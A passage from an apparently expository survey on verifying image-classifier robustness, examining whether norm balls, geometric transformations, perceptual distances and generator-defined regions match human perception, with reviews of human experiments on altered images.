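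A different way of measuring distance might avoid this dilemma. Huang and colleagues say that choosing the distance judiciously is particularly important, and they leave the choice to the user. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the human oracle if, for every image x, all images of x's class are closer to x than any image of another class. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people.

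The proof for digits takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Collect one correctly labelled image of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Measure the distance from a new image q to each of the ten.
3. One of the ten has the same class as q. Because the distance is aligned, this image is closer to q than the other nine.
4. Giving q the label of the nearest image is therefore always correct.

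Given an aligned distance, a perfect classifier would need only ten labelled images. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

The lemma means that nobody should expect to find a simple formula for distance that captures human classes, because such a formula would make the network unnecessary. But an aligned distance has to rank all images correctly, while Assumption 1 asks only for a region around x that stays within the class of x, even if it leaves out nearly the whole class. A tiny L-infinity ball around a clear 3 may satisfy the assumption, even though the L-infinity norm isn't aligned. The lemma therefore rules out an easy way to build regions that contain everything people would call a 3 and nothing else, but it doesn't rule out small regions on which people agree.

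### Colour photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers had made networks robust over large balls. The usual L-infinity radius for colour photographs, 8/255, is about 0.03, a tenth of the smaller radius in their experiment.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for class changes at this smaller radius. The CIFAR-10 network they trained correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attacks fooled it on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, each classified these altered images and rated their confidence as high or low.

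The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, which fell into two groups:

- In 39% of them, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive.
- The others were ambiguous, with no clear object to recognise.

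Under general safety, the network is unsafe on the deceptive images even though it changed its label in the same way most people did. For the ambiguous images, no answer is clearly right, and Assumption 1 is false because people no longer see the original class.

The 727 images make up 7.3% of the test set. This might underestimate how often the assumption fails, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, and nobody searched the balls for images that would change people's answers. It might also be an overestimate, because people sometimes misread the original CIFAR-10 photographs, which have only 32 × 32 pixels, and the count of invalid images doesn't exclude those cases. But people were on average 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, so the alterations clearly affected their answers.

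Including GPT-4 among the raters can't have increased the number of invalid images, because under the researchers' rule an extra rater can make an image valid but never invalid. Without GPT-4, at least 727 images would have been invalid. A greater weakness is that all three human raters belonged to the research team, and three people can't represent everyone.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would be right on 90.46% of all the attacked test images. They added the 7,371 images that the network got right to the average number that people got right among the rest, about 1,675. They assumed that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371, which nobody tested. The attacks also targeted this network, not people. The estimate is close to the level at which they expect networks of this kind to stop improving, however large they become. They take this as a sign that the remaining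 errors come from the attacked images themselves. The match is suggestive, but both estimates have considerable uncertainty.

Fort gives two more examples at 8/255, these from CIFAR-100. An attack on a strong version of his defence changed its label from house to road for one image and from sea to mountain for another. He showed both images at a lecture, with a short list of classes to choose from, and reports that the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the new labels. He doesn't say how many people chose each answer, and a short list may steer people towards an answer they wouldn't have thought of. The demonstration makes it plausible that such images exist but doesn't show how common they are.

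The evidence is less contested at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

#### Changes designed by robust networks

Low resolution isn't the whole explanation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested 119 people online using photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers designed the changes to the photographs using both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust.

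Changes designed using an ordinary network easily fooled similar networks but hardly affected people, whereas changes designed using a robust network had a large effect on people. At an L2 radius of 30, these changes left about 90% of people's answers no longer matching the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing among nine options. The brief display doesn't seem to explain this, because results were much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

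A radius of 30 is large compared with the usual L-infinity balls. These photographs have 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. An L2 distance of 30 allows every value to change by about 20/255, or much greater changes in one place, such as turning a square of 17 × 17 pixels from black to white. The experiment therefore doesn't test Assumption 1 for L-infinity balls of radius 8/255. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, so 30 is small by that standard.

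Gaziv and colleagues chose this range because random changes of up to 30 don't alter what people see. A team that showed people random images from the L2 ball of radius 30 would wrongly conclude that Assumption 1 holds there. People, like networks, tolerate random changes but not carefully chosen ones of the same size. Inspecting samples from a region, whether a norm ball or a pattern region, therefore gives only weak evidence that people see one class throughout it.

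The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern because those altered images also came from attacks on a very robust network. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly find images that people still classify correctly. As networks improve, a larger share of the remaining counterexamples may be images whose alterations also change how people classify them.

### Where the assumption is plausible

The evidence against Assumption 1 comes from L-infinity radii of at least 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but many proofs use smaller radii. Le and Cao's MNIST networks lost most of their certificates as the radius grew from 0.006 to 0.008, and some of the competition's colour networks were trained for radii of 1/255 or 2/255.

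The survey by Redgrave and Czajka gives indirect evidence that people see one class throughout the region for colour photographs at 1/255 and 2/255. If people rarely notice that an image has changed, they will rarely give it a different class. The evidence is indirect because the changes were made to attack networks, and changes chosen to affect people might have a larger effect on them. The images were also larger and sharper than those in CIFAR-10.

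None of these studies tested people on MNIST at radii below 0.3, but the assumption that people see one class throughout the region is plausible for most images at a radius of 0.1. At that radius, a new stroke on a black background can have at most 10% of full brightness, while the original white strokes keep at least 90%. People are very unlikely to read a different digit in such an image if the original was clear. But even a small change could alter how they read an image that was already halfway between a 4 and a 9.

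At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the assumption that people see one class throughout the ball appears to fail for at least several percent of the images. If 7% of the balls contain images that people no longer put in the original class, at most 93% of the test images can have a proof that agrees with people throughout the ball. The 2026 competition networks trained for this radius had certified accuracies of about 35%, so other factors limit what verifiers can prove much more.

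A counterexample also requires much less human judgment than a proof does. To show that a label change is a fault, one only has to establish that people give the same class to x and the counterexample, not to every image in the region. People can check this in a second if the verifier returns the counterexample as a picture. Of the 2,629 altered images that changed the label given by the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, 1,902 (72%) passed the test for validity, so most of the label changes were real faults, even at a radius where Assumption 1 is sometimes false.

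Proofs at large radii are still partly useful for a similar reason. A proof for radius 0.4 covers every smaller ball around the same image, including those in which people see only one class. If the network labels x correctly, its label stays correct up to the distance at which people's answers change, and the mistakes guaranteed by the proof all lie at or beyond that distance. To use the proof this way, someone has to choose a smaller radius within which people plausibly agree, which may differ between images.

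## Regions built from image changes that people tolerate

Shrinking a norm ball makes it more plausible that people see one class throughout it, but it also leaves out most of the images they would put in that class. A photograph of a car at dusk can be far from one of the same scene at noon, although both plainly show a car. Another approach is to build the region only from changes that people tolerate, such as dimmer light or a slight tilt.

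Let T(x, c) be the image x after a change of strength c. The region consists of the images T(x, c) for all c in a set C, and the network is safe if it gives them all the label of x. These changes resemble DLV's manipulations, but c varies continuously and every image comes directly from x, so small changes cannot add up to a large one.

### Brightness as a line segment

Suppose we brighten an MNIST image by adding the same amount b to all 784 pixels. If we ignore the limit at white, b = 0.3 moves the image a large L2 distance, √(784 × 0.09) = 8.4. But the images for b between 0 and 0.3 form a single line segment, because b alone determines how much every pixel changes.

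An L2 ball around x needs a radius of 8.4 to contain this segment. A ball that large also contains images in which 70 pixels have changed from black to white, and Tramèr and colleagues changed the class of some digits by altering about 26 pixels. The segment contains no such images because adding the same amount to every pixel can't create a new stroke, although its brightest images may look washed out.

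Line segments are also easy to verify. In the small network, adding b to both inputs at (2, 1) leaves x1 − x2 at 1, so score B stays at 2. Score A becomes 3 + 2b, so the margin of A is 1 + 2b, which is positive for every b above −0.5. The network is safe for any amount of brightening, even though the largest safe L-infinity ball has a radius of 0.5.

In a larger ReLU network, each first-layer neuron switches on or off at most once along the segment. A first layer of 100 neurons therefore divides the segment into at most 101 pieces, whereas a ball can contain up to 2^100 on/off combinations. Later layers add more pieces, but the margin is linear on each one, so a verifier can compute it piece by piece along the segment. Changing the contrast by scaling every pixel's distance from mid-grey by the same factor also produces a line segment, as does blending x with a fixed blurred copy of itself.

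### Rotation and other geometric changes

To rotate an image, a computer takes each pixel of the new image, finds the corresponding point in the old image, and computes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. As the angle changes, the point moves along an arc, so the rotated images form a curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) considers robustness to such changes inherently much harder to verify than robustness within norm balls, because the pixel values vary so nonlinearly.

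Balunović and colleagues introduced a method called DeepG in 2019, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe in three steps:

1. Rotate x by several sample angles. For each pixel, fit one straight line below the sampled values and another above them.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
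3. Use the constant to move the lines outwards until they also hold between the samples.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 at 0° and 1° but dips to 0.4 halfway between. If the method samples only the two ends, the lower line is constant at 0.5, which is too high. At the midpoint the pixel is 0.1 below the line, and no angle is more than half a degree away. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 per degree, lowering the line by 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 is certainly enough. If the method divides the degree into five equal parts and checks the middle of each, it has to lower the line by only 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

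The verifier passes the resulting bands through the network. Each pixel can vary separately within its band, so the bands also contain images that are not rotations of x, and a failed proof may be a false alarm. Splitting the range of angles into short intervals narrows the bands. This is practical because only the angle's range has to be divided, whereas a grid over a norm ball has to divide the ranges of 784 pixels.

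Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, instead encloses each operation in the transformation separately, including the sine and cosine. Cohen and colleagues say this often gives loose bounds. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's approach but replaces its repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset, with times per image. Both tools proved the same share of images safe.

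| Images and change | Range | Accuracy (%) | Proved (%) | DeepG (seconds) | Super-DeepG (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 30° either way | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift | 1 pixel in each direction | 99 | 98 | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 10° either way | 74 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

For the rotated digits, both tools proved every correctly classified image safe with intervals of 1°, but proved only 86% of the digits safe with intervals of 6°. Part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

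A fast verifier can be used during training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained networks to be provably robust to geometric changes and also verified a network for autonomous driving. For one of these networks, on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 80.47% and proofs for 63.2% of the test images over rotations of up to 10°. Yang and colleagues' fast verifier depends on such training. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it never proved more than 23% of the images, however finely Cohen and colleagues divided the angles.

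Larger images remain difficult to verify. On a TinyImageNet network without geometric training, Super-DeepG proved 18% of the images safe for rotations of up to 5°. Combining changes also adds dimensions to the region. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) covers rotation, scaling and shifts together, which gives the region four dimensions: an angle, a scale and two distances.

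Somebody still has to choose the range. Turning a digit by 30° probably doesn't change its class in most cases, but turning a 6 by 180° makes it a 9. The proof covers whatever range the user enters, so the limit has to come from human judgment.

### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the range by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They selected eight changes from a checklist of computer vision hazards, choosing ones that can occur in practice and could cause an accident, such as frost, blur and altered brightness.

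The strength of an image change is a poor measure of its effect on people. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore score visual change using two existing formulas for image quality. The score is 0 if the first formula indicates that the change is invisible or the second indicates that it improves the picture. Otherwise, the score is 1 minus the second formula's measure of how much visual information survives.

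For each of the eight changes, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of an original photograph and an altered one. About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for originals.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The tolerated range ends where human performance falls significantly below its starting level in a statistical test. They set separate limits for two kinds of performance:

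- Accuracy is the share of answers that match the true class.
- Agreement is the share of altered images that get the same answer as the original. The starting level is the agreement for the 5% of pairs with the least visual change, because people don't always repeat an answer even when the picture hardly differs.

The table shows the limits for ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Hu and colleagues repeated four of the tests with the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

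| Change | Accuracy, ImageNet | Agreement, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
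| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

Many of these limits are close to the maximum of 1, so people can spot a car in a badly degraded photograph. The limits for accuracy and agreement can differ because a person's answers can change without changing their accuracy. If someone gets 90 of 100 images right both before and after a change, but gets a different ten wrong each time, their accuracy is the same even though 20 of their answers have changed. The estimates are rough. For contrast changes, the agreement limit is lower than the accuracy limit on ImageNet but higher on CIFAR-10, and for brightness changes, the paper's text gives limits of 0.80 and 0.86 while its table gives 0.87 for both.

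#### Two requirements for networks

Hu and colleagues turn each limit into a requirement. Within the tolerated range for accuracy, the network must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. Within the tolerated range for agreement, it must keep its own label at least as often as it does for the smallest changes. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels. The two requirements differ in the same way as classification robustness and general safety, but both concern averages, so a network that mislabels one altered image in a hundred could satisfy them even though it would be unsafe in the general sense at that image.

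None of the 13 image classifiers tested by sampling met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the size of the failures varied greatly. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% accuracy to 91.3% under changes of contrast. ResNet50, a widely used network for ImageNet, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% under random noise, and the standard deviation of that difference was 0.61 percentage points. To pass, a network had to be at least 1.645 standard deviations better on the altered images than on the originals. With a standard deviation that large, ResNet50 would have failed even if it had labelled every altered image correctly. The ImageNet networks therefore failed mostly because the test was strict.

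#### From a tolerated range to a safe region

These limits could define a region around each photograph, containing all its frosted versions with a visual change of at most 0.84. Assumption 1 would then hold only if people saw the original class in every version. The experiment shows only that people do about as well on average, so some of the frosted photographs may be unreadable. It also tested only one distinction, and someone who can still tell a car from everything else may no longer be able to tell a taxi from a police car.

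The statistical test also tends to give a wider tolerated range when the experiment is smaller, because with fewer answers it is more likely to miss a real drop in recognition. Suppose people recognise 95% of the originals and 92% of the altered images in some interval. With 1,000 answers this difference is significant and the range ends, but with 100 answers it is not significant, so the range continues.

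Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits depend on the choice of photographs. They compared the curve from the full set of images with the curves from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images, and found them statistically similar. This check is weak because the full set includes all the images in both subsets.

The human evidence and the proofs also cover different changes. Cohen and colleagues verify rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, none of which Hu and colleagues tested on people. The visual change score isn't suitable for these changes because it measures how much a picture has faded or become noisy, not how far its parts have moved. People tolerate a lot of random noise, but noise can alter every pixel independently, so a region containing all possible noise patterns has as many dimensions as a norm ball.

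### Distances computed by a network

A perceptual distance replaces the list of changes with a measure of how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021 training classifiers against every change within a limited distance of this kind. The distance comes from a neural network that has learned to process images. If φ(x) is the vector of its hidden activations for x, suitably scaled, the distance is

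d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.

The region contains every image y with d(x, y) below some limit, so it is the set of images that a hidden-layer ball allows. The hidden layer may, however, belong to a network other than the classifier. Like other hidden-layer regions, this one can include images that look quite different from x and leave out images that look the same.

A perceptual distance also makes proofs harder. An L-infinity ball gives the verifier limits on every pixel from the start. With a perceptual distance, the verifier has to determine which images φ allows and, at the same time, what the classifier can output for them.

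Tramèr and colleagues' lemma implies that a distance that perfectly matches human classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so some mismatch is likely. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) regard limits on perceptual measures as more promising than limits on pixels, but they cite evidence that the standard measures don't necessarily agree with human perception.

### Regions drawn by a generative model

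The section on hidden layers introduced regions of latent codes, which suit changes that have no simple formula, such as snow on a street sign. A generative model can learn such a change from pairs of pictures, one with it and one without. Wong and Kolter developed this approach in 2020, and Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used it for verification. Their generator G takes an image x and a latent code and draws a changed version of x. The region is

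S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where two further networks compute μ(x), the typical code for x, and σ(x), how much codes for x usually vary. A larger δ allows more unusual changes.

To verify a classifier on this region, Wu and colleagues put the generator in front of the classifier and treat the pair as one network with input z. The region is then an ordinary norm ball of codes. Generators usually end with smooth S-shaped functions, one for each pixel value, but many verifiers handle only ReLU. The method therefore first encloses each S-shaped function between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that is possible only because the lines are loose, the method adds a line with one bend to exclude it and tries again.

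The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method proved safe for each change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These values of δ are hard to relate to what people tolerate. Since σ(x) depends on the image and the generator, the same δ can mean thick fog in one picture and thin fog in another. For rotation, an angle is a much clearer measure, so a generator is mainly useful for changes that have no formula.

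Accuracy on generated images was again a poor predictor of what a verifier could prove. Wu and colleagues compared ways of training an MNIST classifier to withstand shear. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier proved 37.0% of the images safe for the first and 73.8% for the second. Timeouts may account for some of the missing proofs. The best network, with 86.6%, had been trained on generated images with the same kind of change.

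### Does the guarantee depend on the generator?

Wu and colleagues accept the objection that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. The proof holds for every image the generator produces from the permitted codes, however odd, so its usefulness depends on how well those images match reality.

A generator can fail by leaving out changes that occur in reality. In the extreme case, it returns x unchanged for every code. The region then contains only one image, so every classifier is safe on it for every δ. Wong and Kolter partly addressed this by proving that if the generator's training error is low enough, then for most real pairs of original and changed images, some permitted code produces an image within a small distance β of the changed one. The classifier's label could still change within that distance. Ruling this out would require also proving the classifier safe within distance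 β of every generated image.

The generator can also produce foggy pictures that no longer show a recognisable car, which a classifier must still label "car" to count as safe. Wong and Kolter's theorem doesn't exclude such pictures, and a generator that covers more real fog may well produce more of them.

Wu and colleagues reply that when the verifier finds a counterexample, people can inspect it and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This works for counterexamples, but a successful proof provides no image to inspect, and a generator that leaves images unchanged guarantees a successful proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes this work as a chapter, therefore also recommends that people check the generated changes.

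Norm balls also rely on an untested claim about people, so the objection applies to them as well as to generators. But anyone can measure whether a new photograph lies in a norm ball, while checking whether a generator could have produced it requires searching through the codes. The published experiments also don't settle how well generators capture real weather. Despite their paper's title, Wu and colleagues created the fog and other changes with software, so their generators learned to imitate simulated fog.

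### Testing a region with people

*SCOOTER* describes a procedure for testing altered images on people. It deals with unrestricted adversarial examples, which are made by changes, such as recolouring, that are not limited to a norm ball. Fazlija and colleagues define these examples by the answers of many people instead of a human oracle with a single answer. People's most common label for the altered image must be the same as for the original, and the network must give a different label. People must also rate the altered image as hardly more "modified" than unaltered images from the same source, with average ratings that differ by at most 0.2.

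The condition on the class suits gradual changes because it allows people to disagree, but it is quite lenient. If 95% of people call the original image a bird, and 40% call the altered image a bird while 35% call it a plane, the most common answer is still "bird", so the condition is met. A test of Assumption 1 would also need a minimum level of agreement.

The limit of 0.2 allows an equivalence test, which avoids the problem with Hu and colleagues' tolerated ranges. The researchers have to show that the difference is small, so having too few answers makes that conclusion harder to reach instead of easier. In the example above, 100 answers would not be enough to show that accuracy had fallen by less than two percentage points.

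The procedure also excludes people whose answers would be unreliable. Participants must identify five colour-blindness plates and show that they understand the task, and further checks detect inattention. A session takes about 18 minutes. In the first large study, with 346 participants, Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a common type of image generator. People noticed the changes made by all six. The AI model GPT-4o consistently flagged only four, so it can serve as a first screen but cannot replace people.

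These results give reason not to assume that generated images look natural. But like the survey with bird photographs, they concern whether people notice a change, not which class they see.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) asked people to classify images after changes much too large to miss. His program changed CIFAR-10 images by at least a chosen L2 distance while keeping the network's label the same. Participants chose a class or answered "cannot tell", and nobody saw the same image at two strengths of change. They also judged unaltered images, as a check on attention. Images with random noise of the same L2 size were included to help separate the effect of the pattern from that of its size.

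| L2 distance | People correct (%) | "Cannot tell" (%) | Network correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 7 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 | 100 |
| 8 | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| 12 | 9 | 78 | 100 |
| 16 | 8 | 83 | 100 |

Only five people took part, and each row is based on 12 to 40 judgements, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the fall from 88% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance. At the greatest distances the network confidently labels pictures in which people see nothing at all, so a constant label is no evidence that a picture is still recognisable. A region that contains these pictures violates Assumption 1. The pictures are not invariance-based adversarial examples, however, because people do not assign them to a different class.

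The "cannot tell" option matters because people who saw nothing in Hu and colleagues' experiment had to guess between "car" and "not car", and such guesses are often right. Borji's comparison with random noise was less conclusive. At a distance of 5, people recognised 63% of the designed images and 50% of the noisy ones, but five participants are too few to confirm that difference.

The number of dimensions limits these tests as much as it limits verifiers. People can check rotations of up to 30° either way in steps of 1° by looking at 61 pictures per digit, and a rotation between two steps is very unlikely to surprise them. Combining three such changes takes 226,981 pictures per digit. For a generator with a long latent code, people can see only a sample of the images, and the experiments on norm balls showed that a sample can easily miss the images that change people's answers.
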